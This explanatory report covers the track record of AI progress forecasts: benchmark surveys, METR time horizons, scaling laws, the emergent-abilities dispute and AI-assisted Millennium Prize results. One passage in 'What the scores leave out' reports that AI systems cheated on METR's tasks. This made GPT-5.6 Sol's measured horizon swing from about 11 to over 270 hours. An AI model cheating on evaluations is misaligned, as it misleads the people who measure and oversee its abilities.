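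The curve also changes which errors look large. In units of ability, the 7-point error on SWE-bench Verified is 0.55 and the nearly 13-point error on OSWorld is 0.57, so the two forecasts were about equally wrong, in opposite directions. Cybench still stands out, with an error of 1.03. These conversions assume a ceiling of 100%, but some respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to level off at 90% because of flawed questions. With that ceiling, the SWE-bench Verified error would be 1.6, the largest of the three.

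Saturation doesn't explain the error in the 2021 forecasts. On the same scale, the Hypermind forecasters expected MATH ability to grow by 0.7 units in the first year, but it grew by 2.6.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed the *time horizon*, which measures the length of the tasks an AI system can do by how long they take a person. Unlike the share of a test that a system passes, it has no built-in ceiling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes.

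METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-curve that shows the system's chance of success falling as the human time increases. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the length at which it is 80%. Task length is always the human time, regardless of how long the AI system takes.

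METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps speeding up to every four months in 2024. Forecasters extend the trend with a simple formula:

horizon after *m* months = starting horizon × 2^(*m* ÷ doubling time)

Small differences in the doubling time matter a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at the end of 2025, and a year of growth from there gives:

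| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 40 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 50 hours |

*METR Time Horizons* (2026), written after METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, argued that the current rate was the fastest of these but would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The rate had not slowed by November, when METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

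The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January that the record would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. She chose a figure slightly above the long-run trend because she was unsure whether the recent acceleration would last. A work week is roughly 40 hours, so her forecast was too low. By then, AI Productivity reports, she had raised it to more than 100 hours, which now looks too high unless the record more than doubles in December.

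### AI 2027 and other forecasts for 2026

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate AI research and then far surpass human abilities. It included many figures that readers could check. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) divided the speed of actual progress by the speed in the scenario, so 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast.

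Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted when averaged by category. The authors preferred this method because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise dominate the average. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%.

AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, up from about 72%. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The time horizon grew almost exactly as the forecasting model implied, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the originally published graph, which contained an error. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, including that coding agents would be useful but unreliable. The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published every figure.

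AI progress can go from behind a forecast to ahead of it within months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI systems had improved at coding faster than the group had expected.

Two of the scenario's figures for the end of 2026 can almost be checked already. The first was that AI would speed up software research 1.9-fold. In November, a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The model behind the scenario also implied an 80% time horizon of about three work weeks. The actual 80% horizon looks far below that, because it must be shorter than the 50% horizon, which is only about one work week.

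The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and its members have been much more cautious. In late 2025 the panel forecast the record on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15 problems, so one more or one fewer would have changed its score by almost seven points, but even four correct answers would have been nearly double the forecast for 2026.

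In the spring, when the record was 1.5 hours, the panel's median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That exceeded the public's forecast more than seven months before the end of the year.

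The panel expected slower progress than the trend implied. Starting from 1.5 hours, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by about September 2027 even at the slow doubling time of seven months. The median superforecaster gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but no slowdown had appeared by November.

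AI Digest has run its survey again for 2026, with results due after the year ends.

### Why the errors shrank

Later forecasters had more data to extrapolate. MATH was new in 2021, and only a couple of models had attempted it. By the end of 2024, most of the survey's benchmarks had a short history of scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because FrontierMath was only weeks old and had almost no history, yet its forecast was the most accurate. However, respondents who answered late enough could see the biggest jump of the period, o3's score, before they predicted the year's scores.

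The survey did better than the 2022 tournament partly because its forecasting horizon was shorter than the tournament's, which was about two years. A shorter horizon doesn't explain the improvement since 2021, because the worst forecast, 12.7% on MATH, was made less than a year ahead.

The choice of forecasters probably matters more. Steinhardt's ranking for 2023 placed the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters, and both above the Hypermind group. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast LiveCodeBench Pro scores a year after the AI Digest survey opened. It had more data and a similar horizon, but its forecast was much further off. Its members follow AI less single-mindedly than AI Digest's readers do. The two groups forecast different benchmarks, though, and a single surprising model can cause a large error in any panel's forecast.

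The AI Digest group's accuracy does not seem to come simply from expecting fast progress. Respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were slightly less accurate, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

Part of the improvement may also be due to chance, since the survey covers five related benchmarks in a single year. If OpenAI had announced o3 a few weeks later, after most people had answered, the FrontierMath forecast would probably have looked much worse.

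### What the scores leave out

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark is useful only if the benchmark tracks something people care about. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and much vaguer goals. An AI system could do well on RE-Bench and still be unable to take over a researcher's job.

The tests, and who runs them, can also change. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, midway through the forecast year. FrontierMath's starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, but the final result came from Epoch AI, which measured o3 at 18.7%. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited 71 published measurements of AI progress and found that 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, so if METR's tasks are unrepresentative, most of those measurements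 have the same flaw.

METR's measure has no fixed maximum, but METR can still run out of sufficiently long tasks. In the set it used until this autumn, only 5 of 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cheating was an even bigger problem, because the results depended heavily on how METR counted it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

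Equal increases in task length may not reflect equal gains in ability, either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed those 228 tasks and found that their difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A rapid rise on the chart could partly reflect a range of tasks that get longer without getting much harder.

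Estimates of how fast time horizons grow seem more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people really take to do the tasks. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The trend is therefore more useful for forecasting when the horizon will double again than for judging whether AI systems can already do a particular week-long job.

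Software is also a favourable case. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI systems did worse when the work was messier or when people judged the result as a whole.

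In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Their update included open-ended tasks as well as long ones. In one task, AI systems designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Most benchmarks contain problems whose answers a computer can check, and developers can train a model directly on such problems. Forecasters have had several years of practice at predicting scores on these benchmarks, but much less at predicting how good AI systems' judgment will be.

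## Scaling laws and abilities that appear suddenly in language models

Most of the people who forecast benchmark scores based their forecasts on how fast scores had been rising and how much time was left. AI developers can also forecast from scale by training a series of small models, measuring how performance changes with size, and extending the curve to a model they haven't built yet. This method works remarkably well for a model's prediction error but much less reliably for the tasks people care about, and researchers disagree about why.

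### The formula for prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. It gives every possible token a probability. Its *loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 if the model gave that token a 25% chance, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and zero if it gave 100%. Researchers average the loss over many tokens.

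Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this average falls along a smooth curve called a power law. They trained models with as many as 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When neither data nor training time holds the model back, the formula is:

loss = (constant ÷ number of parameters) to the power 0.076

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. The loss also follows a power law in computing power, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times as much computing lowers it by about 11%. These gains are small, but some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys later work, reports that nearly every study using this simple form has found an exponent close to 0.05.

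Loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Many researchers therefore add a floor:

loss = a × C⁻ᵇ + c

C is the computing power used in training and c is the floor. Researchers choose a, b and c to match the losses of their small models, then put in the C of the large one. The floor is difficult to estimate from small models alone. In this invented example, two formulas nearly agree on the four small models but differ on a model trained with 10,000 times as much computing as the largest of them:

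| Computing power | Loss if the floor is 1 | Loss if there is no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| 1,000 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.42 | 1.20 |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted a scaling formula with a floor on the loss to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most 1/10,000 of its computing power. OpenAI then used the formula to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without looking at any partial results, and describes it as highly accurate.

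Few technology forecasts have extrapolated a trend this far and been right. But OpenAI had already settled on its method and knew how much computing power it planned to use, while participants in the 2022 tournament had to guess how much companies would spend, and their guesses were far too low.

Scaling laws can also mislead the people who fit them. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.4 times larger and spend the rest mostly on more data. In 2022 a team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. Developers had therefore trained several large models in the meantime on too little text.

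Later research traced the disagreement to technical choices that matter most in small models. One is how researchers tune training settings such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) could not fit a reliable scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. With 64 combinations a law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. They warn that even then, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a scaling law as a local description of the data, not a universal theorem.

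### From prediction error to finished tasks

A lower loss means that a model predicts text better on average, but it doesn't show which jobs the model can now finish. One reason is that many jobs have several steps, and a mistake at any step can ruin the result.

If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the next, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time.

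| Reliability per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Someone who watched only the 20-step task would see almost no improvement as per-step reliability rose from 50% to 80%, and then rapid improvement over the last few percentage points. A test with few tasks makes the change look even more sudden. At 70% reliability per step, the system finishes about one task in 1,250, so a test of 100 tasks would probably record no successes.

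Real steps are not independent, and a system that notices its own mistakes can go back and fix them. Still, something like this compounding seems to happen in practice. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite an analysis by Ord in which METR's time-horizon data fit an exponential decline in success as tasks get longer. They put the horizon for 80% reliability at roughly a quarter of the horizon for 50%. (A perfectly constant risk of failure per minute would make it about a third.)

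A forecaster can sometimes undo the compounding with logarithms. The negative logarithm of the success rate on 20 steps is 20 times the negative logarithm of the success rate on one step. If the one-step logarithm follows a power law, so does the 20-step logarithm, even though the 20-step success rate seems to jump.

OpenAI used a formula of this kind to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the computing power. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. They were very accurate for one group of problems and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

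However, this method needs a success rate above zero. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and its formula covered only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once given many attempts. The formula therefore couldn't predict when a model would first solve a problem that all the smaller ones had failed, which is what someone worried about a new ability would most want to know.

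On multiple-choice tests, a model's accuracy can fall even as it gives the right answers more probability. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over words that aren't among the choices. A larger model gives the same two answers 6% and 8%. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 3.9 to 2.8, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

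In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to measure how the scoring method affects the link between computing power and performance. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer rose steadily with computing power, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared the right answer only with the other available choices, the share of questions with a correlation that high fell to 40%. Converting the probabilities into right-or-wrong marks weakened the relationship further. To predict these marks, a forecaster would need to predict how the probability the model gives each wrong answer will change, which the usual scaling laws don't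 cover.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which performance seemed to appear suddenly. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart, the score stays near random guessing and then climbs well above it.

OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on one arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about five times as much computing. Wei and colleagues stress that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed, since better training data can lower it.

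The charts also have few points. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so an apparent jump from one size to the next could have been a steady improvement across a roughly eightfold range in which no models were tested.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. If each token of an answer gets steadily more reliable, a score that requires every token to be right will still rise sharply, because the probabilities of getting each token right multiply.

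"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on the GPT-3 family. With right-or-wrong scoring, performance jumped as models grew, but the same answers showed smooth improvement when scored by their distance from the correct one. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

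The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests and the source of many claimed emergent abilities. More than 92% of those claims involved one of two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests used those rules. Stronger evidence came from LaMDA, whose jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when the researchers scored the same tests with the Brier score. They also created jumps in image-processing models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

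Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that strict scoring rules are often the right ones. A person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 isn't much help. He accepted that a smoother measure would be valuable if it let researchers predict when the strict score would rise, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already checked six of the BIG-Bench tasks and found that loss was improving in models too small to score above chance, but they couldn't use this to predict where the jump would come. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a flat score can hide steady progress, which helps a forecaster who knows what to measure. However, their experiments rescored existing models and did not forecast when a larger model would pass a strict test.

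Some jumps also remain when performance is measured differently. Wei cites a task of converting phonetic symbols, where the loss curve itself bends sharply. He also mentions Hindsight Neglect, a task on which several successive models did worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 suddenly did well. Someone extending that trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On the exam questions, the probability the models gave to the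 right answer showed the same threshold, so right-or-wrong marking did not create the threshold.

A developer who knew about the loss threshold of 2.2 could use a scaling law to forecast when the next model would pass it, much as someone who knew the width of the Atlantic could have forecast the first non-stop flight. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models that passed it. It also applies only to their data and type of model, so it wouldn't carry over to another company's system or a different ability.

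Chance may explain some of the rest. Training starts from random numbers, and researchers can usually afford to train only one large model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on long addition hundreds of times from different random starting points. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, models that had learned a general method and models that hadn't, with few in between. The share that had learned it rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could have seen either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the starting points.

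The researchers found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture that included some exam questions. One group of the models scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format, while the rest scored at or above chance. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

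These experiments used small models and partial retraining, so they don't show how much luck affects the largest systems. If luck does matter there, the best possible forecast for a single training run would be a probability that the ability appears, however much data forecasters had about smaller models.

Some abilities are also impossible for small models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can't solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. Zhao and colleagues found a similar minimum size for addition, but it was well below the sizes at which most of their models succeeded. The size at which an ability becomes possible can therefore be much smaller than the size at which researchers first notice it.

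### Predicting task scores from scale

Since 2024, researchers have tested how well they can predict task performance from scale, and their results look contradictory. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and sorted them by how scores changed with scale. Scores improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or rose abruptly.

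Small changes in the experiment also changed the curves. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used, and found that three behaved differently between the teams. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one team's results but went up and down in the other's. Limited data explains part of this. One task seemed to have no trend only because the models in one study were too similar, and a wider range of models revealed a trend. Still, a developer can't assume that a neat curve in someone else's paper will hold for a new model.

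Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) were more successful in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of accuracy, the same kind of formula OpenAI had used for HumanEval. They then predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as any in the fit. The error averaged 2 percentage points and ranged from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

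Earlier methods predicted loss from computing power and then the score from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting the score directly from computing power works better, because errors in the predicted loss no longer carry over into the predicted score.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple controlled the training of all their models, while Lourie and colleagues collected results from other people's experiments. The Apple team also chose popular benchmarks and, when fitting the formula, left out any model that scored less than 5 points above chance. Excluding those scores is reasonable because they are mostly noise, but the formula, like OpenAI's method, therefore applies only once an ability has begun to show.

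In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 past training runs instead of looking for one formula. From the first 20% of a new model's training, the network forecast how that model's scores would develop. Its average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula, even though they gave the formula the model's true future loss. The network's 80% intervals contained the actual score 78% of the time.

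On MMLU, the collection of exam questions, always predicting the average score from past training runs gave an error of 3.9 points. The standard formula did little better, with an error of 3.6, while the neural network's error was 2.0. The formula's errors were also about four times as large on unfamiliar kinds of model as on the kind it was fitted to. The network did better on unfamiliar kinds, but it needs data from the start of a model's training, so it can't forecast a model that nobody has started to build.

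*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) gives more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular ability and reports an even smaller typical error, about one point. That figure is also for predictions made during training.

An error of two points is much smaller than the errors of 7 to 20 points that AI Digest's respondents made on several benchmarks for 2025. But the respondents had a harder task, because they had to forecast how much computing power companies would use and what new techniques they would invent, as well as the resulting scores.

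Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a finding that may explain why this work has made only limited progress. Models that reach the same loss on the same training data tend to have the same abilities, even when researchers can't predict those abilities. Loss is therefore a good basis for comparing existing models, but a poor guide to what a future model will be able to do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the think tank RAND. They count scaling laws among the inputs with real predictive value, but want governments to build monitoring systems that can detect sudden changes as well as extend trends.

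### Whether recent progress was scaling

A scaling law describes what happens when developers enlarge a method without changing it. Some of the most surprising advances came about this way. OpenAI made GPT-2, for example, by scaling up its first GPT model to about ten times the parameters and data. According to *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), this gave GPT-2 qualitatively new abilities, including writing long, coherent passages of text.

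Experts have also called for a new method when a larger model would have been enough. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause and proposed training a model with a different type of design. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM later beat chance with the same type of design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much training computation.

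But developers usually change the method and the scale together. To separate the two, researchers ask how much extra computing power the old method would need to match the new one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates this for the corrected balance between model size and data that Hoffmann's team recommended. The better balance was equivalent to using 1.75 times as much computing power for a model the size of GPT-2, and four times as much for one the size of PaLM.

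Because the same improvement helped larger models more, nobody can divide progress neatly between scale and method. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, is an extreme case. Wei and colleagues found that it beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Without the technique, the extra scale improved performance less.

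The available estimates suggest that greater scale and better methods both played a large role. Epoch AI's estimates of yearly growth imply that better algorithms contributed about as much as higher spending, or more, although cheaper chips also added computing power. Steinhardt attributed slightly more of one year's progress on the MATH benchmark to a larger and better-trained model than to a new training technique.

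Reasoning models are the hardest case to classify. Developers have a trained language model attempt many problems, often in mathematics or programming, whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did when it got the answer right. The resulting model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it uses more computing power on each question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Margondai and colleagues report that the best model scored 39% in late 2023, compared with 65% for experts with doctorates. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reasoning model scored 87.7%.

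People who see reasoning models as a result of scaling can point out that none of their parts were new. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning on GPT-4, with rewards based on human feedback, and chain-of-thought prompting was two years old. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes reasoning models as a product of scaled-up reinforcement learning and of search while the model is answering. At least one way of using more computing at that stage follows a predictable curve. Krajewski and colleagues found a formula for how success on programming problems rises when a model can make several attempts, with an average error of 2.8 points on held-out cases. However, making several attempts differs from reasoning at length.

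The argument for a new method is that the earlier scaling laws did not account for it. They relate loss to the computing power used in the first stage of training, and a model can improve greatly through reinforcement learning after that stage. But OpenAI found that reinforcement learning did not raise GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams. Someone who knew GPT-4's loss, and even the exact scaling law behind it, could not have calculated what o3 would score.

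The first reasoning models probably fit best into Henderson and Clark's middle category, familiar parts in a new arrangement, like the portable fan. Later models that use the same training with more computing power are examples of scaling. The label therefore depends on when the comparison starts:

| Advance | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Existing, about ten times larger | New: long, coherent passages of text |
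| PaLM on Word in Context | Existing, with more computing power | New: a score above chance from prompting alone |
| A better balance of size and data | Existing, with a corrected recipe | Familiar: the same loss for less computing power |
| First reasoning models | New arrangement of existing parts | Mostly higher scores on existing tests at first, later Olympiad gold |
| Later reasoning models, compared with the first | Existing, with more computing power | Varies by task |

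Both groups in the 2022 tournament thought AI was very unlikely to win Olympiad gold by 2025. The systems that won gold were reasoning models. If those models count as scaling, the forecasters underestimated how far an existing method would go. If they count as a new method, the forecasters failed to anticipate an invention. That mistake is more forgivable, and a better reading of the trend would not have prevented it.

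## Forecasts that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem

Unlike a benchmark problem, an open problem in mathematics has no known answer, so solving one is always a new result, and forecasters may have no earlier scores to extrapolate. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members to forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

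LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert put the chance that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the other two groups mostly gave similar figures. The experts disagreed a lot with one another. For 2030, a quarter of them said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less. For 2040, the highest tenth of their forecasts were at least 95% and the lowest tenth were 10% or less.

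Many of the sceptics pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or 4% a year. If that rate stayed constant, it would imply the chances in the first row below. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who helped run the study, preferred to count from when the problems were first posed. In the Forecasting Research Institute interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he notes that they were about 100 years old on average. One solution in roughly 700 problem-years gives the much lower chances in the second row.

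| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One solution every 25 years** | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| **One solution every 700 problem-years** | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| **Median expert** | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| **Middle half of experts** | 3–20% | 10–50% | 30–81% |
| **Mayland** | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The first two rows are a reconstruction and cover any solution, with or without AI. Still, the median expert's figures for 2027 and 2030 almost exactly match what you would expect if mathematicians kept solving these problems at their old pace and used AI each time they succeeded.

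### Why the experts disagreed

Experts who gave low probabilities often doubted that the current type of AI could solve these problems at all. They wrote that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and several thought AI would need entirely new architectures. One expert in the field granted that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but said top mathematicians would find those results very easy. Another respondent thought training a model to surpass human experts might be a different task altogether, because developers would have to create suitable problems and rewards.

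These experts also didn't think success on tests would carry over to Millennium problems. AI had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but contestants spend only a few hours on problems that known techniques can solve, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it.

Experts who gave high probabilities mostly thought improvements to existing models would be enough, especially if mathematicians worked with the models and used tools such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. They thought mathematics was well suited to AI because its results can be checked.

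The two camps also treated statements by insiders differently. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". The press later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Optimists often cited this remark. Sceptics mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Mayland's forecast depended most on how far to trust Hassabis.

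### Two solutions in three months

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop a point where the fluid moves infinitely fast. The model proved that it could. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counts this as the second Millennium problem ever solved. Rumours had spread among mathematicians about the proof's origins, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

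A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which would limit how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes the announcement by Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof."

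*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code and how two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement. Several independent programs then checked the logic, including two that come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

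Alpöge worked with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting that might let them combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

There had been little public sign that a proof was near. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than before. This was a fair reading, because proving the result for two-thirds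 of the zeros does not mean that two-thirds of the work is done. For the same reason, nobody could have used the rise from 41.6% to 67.2% to predict a proof in November.

The optimists seem to have been right about the kind of AI system required. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Alpöge used internal Claude models. A year earlier, the optimists had described a large language model working with a proof checker and an expert mathematician. In this sense the method already existed and the result was new, like the aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic after years of gains in range. However, Anthropic may have trained the internal models in new ways, so the type of system already existed but some techniques inside it may not have.

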